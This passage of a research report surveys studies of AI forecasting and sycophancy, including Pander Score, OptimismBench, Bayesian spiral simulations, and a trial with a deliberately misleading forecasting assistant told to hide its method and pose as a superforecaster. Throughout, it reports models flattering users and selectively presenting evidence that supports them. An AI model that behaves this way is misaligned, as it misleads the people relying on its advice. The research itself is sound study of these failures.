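| GPT-4o's forecast | 2.0% |
| Historical average in the data it received | 1.38% |
| What the stocks actually returned | 1.12% |

A return of 2.0% a month compounds to about 27% a year, and 1.12% a month to about 14%. GPT-4o had up to 120 past returns from which to work out the base rate. If it had forecast their average, its forecasts would have been too high by an average of 0.26 percentage points instead of 0.88. The forecasts were too high partly because GPT-4o hardly ever predicted a negative return, but its higher forecasts were also too high. People become less optimistic when researchers ask them to assign probabilities to a range of possible returns, but this method did not help the model.

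GPT-4o's 80% ranges contained the actual return in about 69% of cases. Ranges taken directly from each stock's past returns would have contained it in 78%. The model was too optimistic about the average month, but most of the misses were returns above its high figure, so it also underestimated how often a stock does extremely well. It is less certain how overconfident the model was. In a February 2025 draft, Chen and colleagues used 10,000 cases instead of 500, and the ranges contained the return 76.9% of the time, close to the 79% from past returns. The optimism was as strong in the larger sample, with an average forecast of 2.2% against an actual average of 1.15%. Company executives did far worse in an older survey, where their 80% ranges contained the outcome only 36% of the time, according to Markus' Academy.

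The results of the stock experiments and the tournaments are compatible because the models and conditions differed. In the stock experiments, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had no tools and was given only a column of returns, while the best systems of 2026 can calculate an average with a program before they forecast. Someone who pastes past returns into a chat and asks what comes next is closer to the conditions of the stock experiments, though with a newer model. Asking the assistant to calculate the long-run average first, and to justify any departure from it, would at least make the optimism visible.

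## How a user's own view changes the model's answer

People who ask for advice usually reveal what they hope to hear. Someone who asks a chatbot whether her new restaurant will survive may add that she is confident, that her friends love the food and that she has already left her job. Even a model that can report how often restaurants fail may then raise its estimate of her chances to suit her. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to move its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want by more than the evidence in the user's statement warrants. Some movement is justified, because she has information about her restaurant that the model lacks, and a model that ignored everything she said would be a poor advisor.

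### What a founder's confidence is worth

Suppose that 10% of ventures of a certain kind succeed. Before they start, 90% of the founders who will succeed say they are confident, and so do 80% of those who will fail. The likelihood ratio of "I am confident" is 0.90 / 0.80, or 1.125. This moves the odds of success from 1:9 to 1.125:9, a probability of 11.1%. Hearing that the founder is confident should raise the estimate by about one percentage point.

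Because 80% of founders who fail are confident, confidence can be at most 1 / 0.80 = 1.25 times as common among those who succeed, so the estimate can be no higher than 12.2%. A model's answer of 30% would be correct only if confidence were nearly four times as common among those who succeed. An admission of doubt is more informative. Founders who succeed make one half as often as those who fail (10% compared with 20%), so it halves the odds of success and lowers the estimate to 5.3%.

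Other statements justify a much larger change. If 30% of the founders who succeed and 5% of those who fail have a signed contract with a big customer before they open, the likelihood ratio is 6, and the model should raise its estimate from 10% to 40% when a founder mentions such a contract. The same increase would be badly sycophantic if she had mentioned only her confidence, so counting how often a model changes its answer is not enough to measure sycophancy.

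### Measuring the shift

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating by asking the same question in three ways. A model first estimated how probable an outcome was given some evidence, for example how an unfinished negotiation would end. It answered again after reading that a named third person believed the outcome would happen, and again after reading that the user believed it ("I believe"). If the third person's opinion is as informative as the user's, any extra change in the model's estimate when the user holds the belief is sycophancy.

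The six models in the main results, all small or inexpensive, moved their answers towards the user's opinion. On average, that opinion multiplied the odds by about 1.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.5 for GPT-4o mini and 3.2 for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. Those shifts would turn the founder's 10% into 11%, 14% and 26%. But GPT-4o mini moved almost as far when the opinion was a third person's, so most of its shift was a response to opinions in general. The Llama model hardly reacted to the third person's opinion, so nearly all of its shift depended on the opinion being the user's.

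Atwell and colleagues then trained the Llama model on answers consistent with its own probabilities. In one version, the extra shift for the user fell from a factor of 3.2 to 1.1. But the model now also followed the third person, so its total shift fell only to 2.2. Measuring only the extra shift for the user would have made the training seem far more successful than it was.

Atwell and colleagues also calculated what each model should have answered by Bayes' rule, given its own probabilities. The user's opinion moved the answer closer to that figure when the model had given the evidence too little weight, and further away when it had given the evidence too much. Raising an estimate that is too low usually improves it, and they describe such improvements as right for the wrong reason. Their Bayesian figure gives the user's opinion no weight, so even the one-point change that the founder's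 confidence deserves would count as an error.

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tested 18 newer models with messages in ordinary prose. Models wrote 32 messages, ranging from sceptical to convinced, about each of 349 claims about the world, such as one on how social media affects teenagers' anxiety. Other models then judged how probable the claim seemed from each message and from each reply. The Pander Score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds against the message's. With a score of 20, the reply moves a fifth as far as the user's apparent belief.

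The table shows scores for conversations and for tasks, in which the user asks for work that takes the claim for granted. The last two columns apply these scores to the founder. They show the estimate the model would give someone who sounds 90% sure of success, if it would give a neutral user an estimate of 10%.

| Model | Score, conversation | Score, task | Founder's 10% becomes, conversation | Founder's 10% becomes, task |
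|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 | 17% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 | 14% | 32% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 | 13% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 | 11% | 14% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 | 11% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 | 10% | 14% |

On the same assumptions, a model that weighted the founder's confidence correctly would score about 5, so the lowest scores in conversation are close to correct. The task scores are more worrying, because a founder is at least as likely to ask for a pitch or a financial plan as for a probability. Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly mattered. In one, the user wanted a health sign containing an exaggerated figure. Grok 4.6 repeated the figure, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected one. A model could likewise write the founder's plan using the usual survival rate.

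The exact scores depend on which models act as judges. When Botas and colleagues used each judge alone, the task scores differed by 6 to 34 points, though the ranking hardly changed. They also warn that a model with rigid beliefs would score well even if it ignored good evidence.

### Hopeful stories about businesses and projects

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) comes closer to the founder's question. Cho and Koshiyama gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, including business ventures and personal projects, and asked separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure. For 14 of the models, the two answers added up to more than 100%, by between 4 and 17 points on average, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as optimism. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sum was below 100% by 5 and 8 points. The interpretation is debatable, because a model that answers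 60% for success and 50% for failure may only tend to accept whichever outcome it is asked about.

In a separate experiment on two of the models, Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence to a scenario, for example saying that the founder had ten years of industry experience or had never run a startup. Estimates for the favourable and unfavourable versions differed by 20.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. Near 50%, a gap of 20 points changes the odds by a factor of about 2.3. Experience is real evidence, so some of this difference is justified, but the scenarios are invented, so there are no outcomes to show how much.

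Changing "a person" to "you" or "your friend" moved the estimates by less than 2 points. The estimates therefore depended on the story's details and hardly at all on whose venture it was. This is only weak evidence against sycophancy, because users can ask about themselves without revealing which answer they hope for.

When a scenario stated the base rate, every model repeated it, and the imbalance between success and failure disappeared. That is encouraging, but those scenarios checked only that the models could report a number they were given. A harder test would state the base rate and then add the hopeful story. Warning GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic lowered its average estimate only from 49.5% to 46.0%.

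The form of the question affected the models' answers more than the warning did. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, all the models rated the opportunities as more significant than the risks. When Cho and Koshiyama asked how strongly the models recommended going ahead, six of the seven leaned towards caution. The same assistant could therefore tell a founder that her opportunities are more significant than her risks and still give her a cautious recommendation.

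Chatbots can be much less cautious in real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, in one case calling an idea "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". These logs come from conversations that had gone badly wrong, so the figure is weak evidence of how often chatbots talk this way when giving ordinary business advice. Neither study compares a model's estimate for a real venture with the venture's outcome.

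### Stored profiles and long conversations

Many assistants now keep a profile of the user, which gives them more to agree with. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta measured how this affects 14 models, including two of Meta's own. They wrote 3,298 messages as invented people and labelled each claim by how well founded it was. They counted a reply as inappropriate agreement only if it accepted a claim that it should have corrected or qualified.

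| What the model received before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the same user | +7.0 points |
| The same profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.5 points |
| The same profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 points |
| Long conversation with some user, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.5 points |

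Personal content made the models more agreeable, even when it came from a different user. Conversation length alone did not, since a long exchange about science and programming slightly reduced agreement. The effect of a profile placed directly before the message ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports another set of tests in which memory profiles were also associated with more agreement, but information about the user did not make GPT-5.1 more sycophantic.

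The user's tone mattered more than the profile. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from people who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from people who seemed open to it. A founder who asks what could go wrong is therefore likely to get a more honest answer than one who says her mind is made up.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined whether training causes inappropriate agreement. In three collections of human ratings, people preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often when agreement was right. The researchers then trained a small model with an AI judge that rewarded qualities such as supportiveness. For 20 qualities chosen as likely to encourage flattery, rewarding the quality produced about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than rewarding its opposite.

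### A user who applies Bayes' rule

A user who reasoned perfectly might seem safe from an agreeable assistant. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this with a simulation. The user wants to know which of two hypotheses is true and starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each hypothesis with the probability she currently gives it.
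2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. If it is impartial, it picks at random and reports truthfully. If it is sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and may invent it.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false hypothesis. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot but happened in half of the conversations with one that was always sycophantic. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

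Stopping the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it. In a single round, when the user states the false hypothesis, an impartial chatbot reports evidence for it 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence supports it, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). The user treats each report as a fair sample, so on average her belief moves away from the truth even though every report is true. A founder who hears only true stories of restaurants that prospered is misled in much the same way.

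Simulated users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, and estimated how often from its replies, became falsely certain much less often. They still did worse than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. More frequent sycophancy was easier for them to detect. Users who initially assigned the truth a higher probability were also falsely certain less often, so it helps to know the base rate before the conversation begins. The simulation doesn't include other sources, which real users can consult and which are their most obvious protection.

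Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically. In their model, the chatbot gives examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true, and the user takes them for a fair sample of the world. Each user becomes more certain, but users as a group get no closer to the truth. If everyone starts out 70% sure of one hypothesis, about 70% eventually become convinced of it and about 30% of its rival, regardless of which is true. Taking the examples for a fair sample is the users' only mistake; they are otherwise unbiased and don't count the same evidence twice.

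### Experiments on users' certainty

Batista and Griffiths then tested the idea on 557 people, who saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". GPT-5.1 supplied a new sequence after each of the first two guesses, and people rated their confidence from 0 to 100 each time.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
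|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1 had about the same effect without instructions as when Batista and Griffiths told it to confirm people's guesses. Telling it to praise people enthusiastically did not make the results worse, since 11.8% of that group found the rule. The choice of examples seems to have done more harm than the flattering tone. The random sequences worked well partly because the experimenters knew the rule and could sample fairly from all the sequences that fitted it. For a founder, the closest equivalent is a reference class, a list of all similar ventures, including those that failed.

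Agreeable assistants can also make people more sure of themselves in personal matters. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments in which 1,604 people considered conflicts with others and received either sycophantic or more critical replies. The sycophantic replies left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The experiments compared two kinds of AI reply, so they don't show whether people would have been better off without AI.

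*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group without AI, and its results are the best evidence against the more pessimistic predictions. About 1,500 people each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting a company's earnings or revising a probability after a signal. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes. The chatbot was measurably sycophantic, as 62% of the points it raised supported the person's leaning.

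The chats nevertheless narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among people who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chats would widen the gap. On tasks with a correct answer, the chats improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. People also became more confident in their decisions, so greater confidence after talking to an assistant does not always mean the conversation did harm.

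When Conlon and Schwardmann prompted the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the share of considerations supporting the user rose to 77% and almost all of the convergence disappeared. Sycophancy therefore cancelled the benefit of advice, but it didn't make people's choices more extreme than they would have been without a chat. One explanation is that people expect some flattery and discount it. Another is that 38% of the considerations in the ordinary chats went against the user, whereas a fully sycophantic chatbot in the simulations gives contrary evidence only when it can't avoid it. People are also less attached to a short experimental task than to a restaurant they have left their job to open, so a founder might make less use of the opposing arguments.

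### Newer models and useful corrections

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models and found no significant change in sycophancy since 2024. Every model, including Claude Fable 5.1, gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Fable 5.1's predecessor, Fable 5, had a Pander Score near zero in conversation. Both results can be true because a model can give more arguments for the user's side without changing how probable it makes the claim sound.

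Less sycophancy is also not always better. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four recent models on exam questions, each with a suggestion that contradicted the model's own answer and was correct half the time. Claude Opus 5 was much less likely than Claude Sonnet 5 to adopt a wrong suggestion, but also much less likely to adopt a correct one. Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% and 98% of the time, respectively.

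Instructions to resist the user had the same side effect of making models less responsive to trustworthy sources. When Shapira and colleagues told the models that only a private grader would see the answer, the models still followed the user's false beliefs about as often. This suggests that the models give too much weight to claims in the prompt in general, and that seeking the user's approval explains little of this kind of sycophancy.

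*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one after the user objects "regressive", and the reverse "progressive". But the outcome alone doesn't show whether a change was justified, because a model that changes its answer only because the user insists has made a mistake even if the user is right.

Corrections matter especially for base rates because the user often knows which reference class fits. Suppose an assistant uses the survival rate of all new restaurants to give a founder's restaurant a 10% chance of surviving, and she replies that it belongs to a chain whose published records show that 60% of new branches survive. The assistant should switch to the chain's figure but still give almost no weight to how confident she is. If the exam results carry over to such questions, Opus 5 would be less likely than Sonnet 5 to defer to her confidence, but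 also less likely to use the chain's records.

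## A trial of forecasters with good and deliberately bad assistants

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) varied how an assistant treated base rates and checked whether the people who consulted it made better forecasts. This is the most direct test so far of whether an advisor that neglects base rates harms the people it advises. On average, people whose assistant was told to ignore base rates forecast about as well as people whose assistant was told to start from them, and both groups did better than a control group. But one question about bitcoin strongly affects the comparison between the two assistants, and on the other five questions the bad assistant seems to have made the typical forecast worse.

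### Two assistants and a control group

On 21 November 2023, 1,152 people recruited through the research platform Prolific forecast six numbers that they could not yet look up:

- the closing value of the Dow Jones Transportation Average, an index of American transport shares, on 29 December
- how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December
- Bitcoin's hash rate, the number of calculations its network makes per second, on 31 December
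- how many commercial flights would operate worldwide on 31 December
- how many AI papers would appear on the preprint site arXiv in December
- the price of a dollar in Russian rubles on 30 December

Each person received $5, and three people drawn at random from the ten most accurate won another $100. The researchers excluded 161 people who failed an attention check or never used their assistant, which left 991.

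Every participant received a link to a chat page that looked like ChatGPT. They had to send at least one message but could otherwise use the assistant as much as they liked. The trial randomly assigned three in seven participants to the good assistant and two in seven to each of the other two.

The good assistant was GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, prompted to act as a superforecaster. Its instructions were to find reference classes of similar past events, take its first estimate from their base rates, and then adjust for current information. It also had to give arguments on both sides and a range of likely values. The prompt included ten rules from a book on superforecasting that Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers, had co-written.

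The bad assistant, which the researchers call "noisy", was the same model prompted to act as a forecaster with a terrible record who never considers base rates, comparison classes or other people's predictions. It had to take an extreme position, admit no uncertainty, leave out contrary evidence and make its forecast "very different from any historical trend or expected value". It also had to hide all this and pose as an accurate superforecaster. These instructions go beyond base-rate neglect because the assistant had to avoid forecasts near the base rate, which a forecaster who merely ignores it might still make by luck.

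The control group chatted with DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker OpenAI model that was told to be helpful but give no forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues chose this over a group without AI so that everyone would spend similar effort on the questions. They considered the model about as capable as the free chatbots of the time.

### Measuring the errors

The error on each question is the distance between the forecast and the actual number. People could type any number they liked, and some were wrong by enormous amounts, so the researchers processed the errors in three steps:

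1. For each question, they limited the influence of the lowest 5% and highest 5% of errors.
2. They divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question, which puts rubles and flights on a common scale.
3. They capped the results at three standard deviations.

A score of 1 therefore means an error as large as one standard deviation in the control group, and lower scores are better. In the first step, the researchers evidently replaced extreme values with less extreme ones, as the technique they name (winsorizing) normally does. They describe this step as removing the values, but a later analysis includes all 5,946 forecasts (six from each of 991 people).

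Schoenegger and colleagues' preregistered plan applied the first step only to the control group. They extended it to everyone because a few outliers had made the groups' averages differ by up to a factor of a thousand on some questions. The reason is sensible, but they made the decision after seeing the data. The first version of the paper, from February 2024, reported average errors of 0.82 for the control group, 0.63 with the good assistant and 0.60 with the bad one. The August 2024 revision reported 0.89, 0.68 and 0.64, so the processing changed the averages but not their order.

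### Average errors with and without bitcoin

In the revised figures, average error was 24% lower among the good assistant's users than in the control group, and 28% lower among the bad assistant's users. Both reductions are statistically significant, but the difference of 0.04 between the two assistant groups is not (p = 0.391, 95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.11).

The researchers had predicted that the good assistant would do better than the bad one. It did so only when they left out the bitcoin question. Errors were then 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 with the good assistant and 0.47 with the bad one. The difference between the two assistants was significant (p = 0.024), though forecasters with the bad one still did better than the control group.

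The Bitcoin question matters this much because many people seem to have forecast the price of one bitcoin instead of the hash rate, as Schoenegger and colleagues suspect. The hash rate was then hundreds of millions of terahashes (trillions of calculations) per second, while one bitcoin cost tens of thousands of dollars. The median forecast was five orders of magnitude higher among the bad assistant's users, and they were no more than half as likely to give a number that could have been the price.

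An answer thousands of times too low has an error almost as large as the true value, while the bad assistant's own forecast, which was 57% too high, has an error only 57% as large. On this question, an instruction to be extreme happened to push people's answers in the right direction.

The good assistant's own forecast was only 49% too low, so its users could have done well by copying it. The published medians imply that most did not. Their typical error was about 2.6, the same as the control group's, while the typical error for the bad assistant's users was about 1.1. Some may never have asked about bitcoin. Others may have copied a figure without converting it from exahashes, a common unit a million times larger than the one in the question.

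### The assistants' forecasts and their users' errors

The researchers also asked each assistant directly for a forecast, giving it only the text of the question. The table compares the errors of those forecasts with the average errors of the people in each group.

| Question | Good assistant's own forecast | Bad assistant's own forecast | Error, control group | Error, good assistant's users | Error, bad assistant's users |
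|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport shares | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Sea arrivals | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Flights | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Rubles per dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

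The good assistant's forecasts were closer to the truth than the bad assistant's on all six questions, but its users had the smaller error on only three. On the flights question, the bad assistant overestimated by 46%, yet its users' average error of 0.03 is the smallest in the table.

Both can be true because of the unit of measurement. Suppose everyone with the bad assistant copied its forecast. Then 0.03 units would equal 46% of the true number of flights, so one unit would be about 15 times the true number, and the control group's average error of 0.39 units would be about six times the true number. Nobody can underestimate by more than 100%, so errors of that size must come from people who guessed far too high, and a 46% overestimate is tiny compared with theirs.

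By the same conversion, the good assistant's users were off by more than twice the true number on average, although their assistant was only 4% too low. Some of them must have entered huge numbers even though a good estimate was available in the chat. The conversion is rough because the assistant may have given different figures in real conversations than in the direct test, but no plausible adjustment would make 46% large on this scale.

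On three of the six questions (transport shares, flights and bitcoin), the bad assistant's users forecast more accurately than the good assistant's users. The bad assistant's own forecasts were least wrong on these three. On the other three, its forecasts were 70% to 471% too high, and the good assistant's users did better. The quality of the advice therefore seems to have mattered once the bad advice was bad enough. With only six questions, this pattern would occur by chance one time in 20, so it is only suggestive.

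### The typical forecaster

Averages give a lot of weight to the people who were most wrong. Schoenegger and colleagues also calculated the median for each question and averaged these medians.

| | Control group | Good assistant | Bad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Median error, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average error without bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
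| Median error without bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The last two rows are, in my reading of the trial's importance for advice, the ones to look at.

 Without bitcoin, the bad assistant lowered the average error but nearly doubled the median error, from 0.15 to 0.28.

For example, suppose the true number is 100 and five people guess 90, 95, 105, 110 and 5,000. Their average error is 986 and their median error is 10. If all five instead copy an assistant's answer of 146, the average and median errors are both 46. Four of the guesses get worse, but the average error falls because the guess of 5,000 is replaced.

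The median forecast of a crowd usually beats most of its members' forecasts because individual errors partly cancel out. The researchers calculated the medians because they worried that this would stop happening if everyone consulted the same assistant. They found no consistent sign that it did. The bad assistant's group had the most accurate median across all six questions but the least accurate when the bitcoin question was excluded, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion about crowds.

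The paper does not make clear whether each figure is the error of the group's median forecast or the median of the individual errors. Either way, the bad assistant made forecasts worse on the five remaining questions. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.27 to 0.31 for its users and 0.12 to 0.18 for the control group, are far from overlapping. The median for the good assistant's users was slightly better than the control group's.

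### Why bad advice might have helped

Schoenegger and colleagues think that much of the benefit came from the conversation. Both GPT-4 Turbo assistants would discuss numbers and make predictions, which may have led people to think harder and more quantitatively. This would explain why both groups beat the control group, but the control group also had a weaker model that refused to forecast, and either difference could explain the result. The researchers did not measure how carefully participants thought. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), also notes that the trial does not show what caused the gain.

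A simpler explanation is that the assistants told people the rough size of quantities those people knew nothing about. Few people could say whether the world has ten thousand flights a day or ten million. This fits the flights question and the gap between averages and medians. It also fits the distribution of errors, because most of the bad assistant's advantage came from fewer forecasts at the trimming limit.

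If this is right, the bad assistant still used base rates. A model that overestimates flights by 46% must be working from some estimate of the usual number, even if its prompt tells it to depart from that number. Its users received a distorted base rate, while many people in the control group had none. The trial then gives little support for neglecting base rates, and is fair evidence that having even a poor one helps.

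The bad assistant may also have been easier to follow. Its prompt required a number with every forecast and forbade expressing doubt, while the good assistant often gave a range and reasons on both sides. On flights, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.10 among the bad assistant's users and 0.50 among the good assistant's users. We would expect this difference if more of the bad assistant's users had copied a single figure. Testing this would require knowing what people thought before the chat, but the researchers collected only one forecast per question.

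The difference between the two assistants may well be due to chance. The published confidence intervals account for variation among people, but not among questions. A rough calculation that treats the six questions as the sample gives a range for the difference from 0.34 in the good assistant's favour to 0.42 in the bad one's. By the same calculation, the good assistant's advantage over the control group is 0.21, with a range from about 0.02 to 0.40, which barely excludes zero.

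### Skill and difficulty

In several other kinds of work, such as customer support and writing, AI has helped weaker performers most. To check whether this holds for forecasting, the researchers first asked all participants to estimate the probabilities of three events, such as Mike Johnson ceasing to be Speaker of the US House of Representatives before the end of the year. They also asked them to guess the other participants' average answer. They classed the half who did best on the two tasks combined as more skilled.

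Neither assistant helped the less skilled half significantly more or less than the skilled half. But the measure of skill was probably too weak to reveal a difference, because it used only three questions, which are very few for telling good forecasters from lucky ones. In the revised analysis, skilled people in the control group did not forecast the six main numbers significantly better than the others (p = 0.232). They did in the first version (p = 0.025), so the result depends on how the researchers trimmed the errors.

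The effect of difficulty is similarly hard to interpret. A tenth of the control group rated the questions' difficulty, and they rated sea arrivals and bitcoin the hardest. Across all six questions, neither assistant's benefit differed significantly between hard and easy questions. When bitcoin was excluded, the bad assistant helped significantly less on hard questions (p = 0.004). But that left sea arrivals as the only hard question, and the bad assistant overestimated it by 471%, so the result may reflect that one forecast rather than difficulty.

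### What the comparison leaves open

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show that either assistant was better than none. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that both assistants might have made people's forecasts worse than they would have been without help, although they think this unlikely. A weak model that refuses to forecast could have distracted people or given them false information about the quantities they were forecasting.

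It also had no group with an ordinary GPT-4 Turbo, so we cannot tell whether the instruction to start from base rates improved on the model's usual advice. When models forecast alone, similar instructions make little difference. The two prompts also differed in confidence, honesty and the use of ranges, so even if people had clearly forecast better with the good assistant, the trial would not have shown whether base rates or one of these other differences was responsible.

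The researchers decided to drop bitcoin after they had seen the results. They give a plausible reason and say that the finding needs further testing. But bitcoin was the question that most favoured the bad assistant, so removing it was bound to help the good one. Removing sea arrivals, which most favoured the good assistant, would have left average errors of 0.75 for the good assistant's users and 0.63 for the bad assistant's. Confusion about units is also normal when people ask for advice on an unfamiliar subject, which is a reason to keep the bitcoin question.

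All six questions asked for quantities, whereas most questions about base rates ask for probabilities. For a share index or an exchange rate, the natural outside view is the recent level and how much it usually moves in six weeks. GPT-4 Turbo could not look these up, and its training data ended in April 2023. The good assistant therefore used the right method with an old base rate, which may be why its forecasts for AI papers and bitcoin, both growing quickly, were only about half the true values.

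Current assistants can search for the latest figures, and the best forecasting systems now match superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. A good assistant today would probably give much better advice than the trial's good assistant did in 2023, but people might still not follow it more closely than a confident bad forecast.

### The search for a replication

Schoenegger and colleagues published the final version in *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems* in 2025 and still called for research into whether the pattern is robust. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with the same three groups since.

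The closest later test, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), shares three researchers with the earlier trial and, unlike that trial, includes people without AI. It used questions with two possible answers, some of them forecasts. People alone got 70.2% right, compared with 82.4% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. The misleading advice clearly did harm, as the rough-size explanation would predict, because a wrong answer to a two-option question contains no useful information about magnitude. But the assistant was assigned an answer to argue for, so the study did not test advice that neglects base rates.

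Two smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that not every assistant helps. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot with 78 people in which access to AI helped some forecasters and hurt others, though Ming sorted them into types only afterwards. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that a consistently wrong assistant still persuaded people 48% of the time when they received no feedback. The forecasters in the 2023 trial also worked without feedback.

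## Other experiments on people who decide with AI advice

Unlike the 2023 forecasting trial, later experiments compared people who had an AI assistant with people who worked alone or talked to colleagues. Their results conflict. In one large experiment, an assistant helped people keep to a stated base rate. In another, executives' forecasts of a share price got worse after they asked ChatGPT about it.

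### A stated base rate and one bad trip

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company, ran the closest thing to a direct test of base-rate neglect with a chatbot. For *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), BIT asked 3,793 adults in the UK and the US a series of short questions online. In one, participants imagined driving a taxi passenger who has to reach the airport on time. A very accurate app shows that 15% of drivers who take the motorway arrive late, compared with 11% of those who go through an industrial area. The driver takes the industrial route. Half of the participants then read that the passenger caught the flight, and the other half read that the taxi got stuck behind a truck and the passenger missed it. All participants then chose a route for the next airport run.

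One late trip is very little evidence against the industrial route. If the app's figure comes from 100 trips, 11 of them late, adding the new one raises the rate to 12 in 101, or 11.9%, still well below the motorway's 15%. The extra trip would make the motorway look better only if the figure came from about 21 trips or fewer.

Without AI, the missed flight still made people 32 percentage points more likely to choose the motorway. Among people who had to consult an AI assistant before answering, it made them only 10 points more likely to do so. BIT calls the error outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out. It also fits the definition of base-rate neglect, because people gave a single case more weight than a rate drawn from many.

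The assistant was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its instructions included the full question, so it only had to compare 11% with 15%, and models usually handle stated base rates well. The experiment also shows that people will often act on such advice even after a vivid bad experience, or at least an imagined one. It doesn't show what would happen if the driver had no app and the assistant had to find the two rates itself.

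### Sunk costs, anchors and decoys

BIT assigned people at random to four groups. One had no AI. Another could click to chat with the assistant but did not have to. A third had to consult it, and a fourth had to consult a version with instructions to encourage reflection instead of giving answers. All four groups faced three more questions on well-known errors:

- **Sunk cost.** A club has booked a hotel room for a meeting, and then a library offers a better room free. Some people read that the club had already paid $300 that it could not get back, and others that it had paid $30.
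- **Anchoring.** People said whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below a random number, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated it. The true figure is about 9,900.
- **Decoy.** People chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive bundle of print and online access. Half of them also saw a print-only subscription at the same price as the bundle, which nobody should prefer.

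The table shows how much each irrelevant detail changed people's answers. The figures for optional and reflective AI are calculated from BIT's regression results.

| | No AI | Optional AI | Required AI | Reflective AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed flight: more people choose the motorway | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Larger sunk cost: more people keep the hotel | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
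| Higher anchor: typical estimate of births rises | 24,000 | about 10,000 | 2,000 | about 20,000 |
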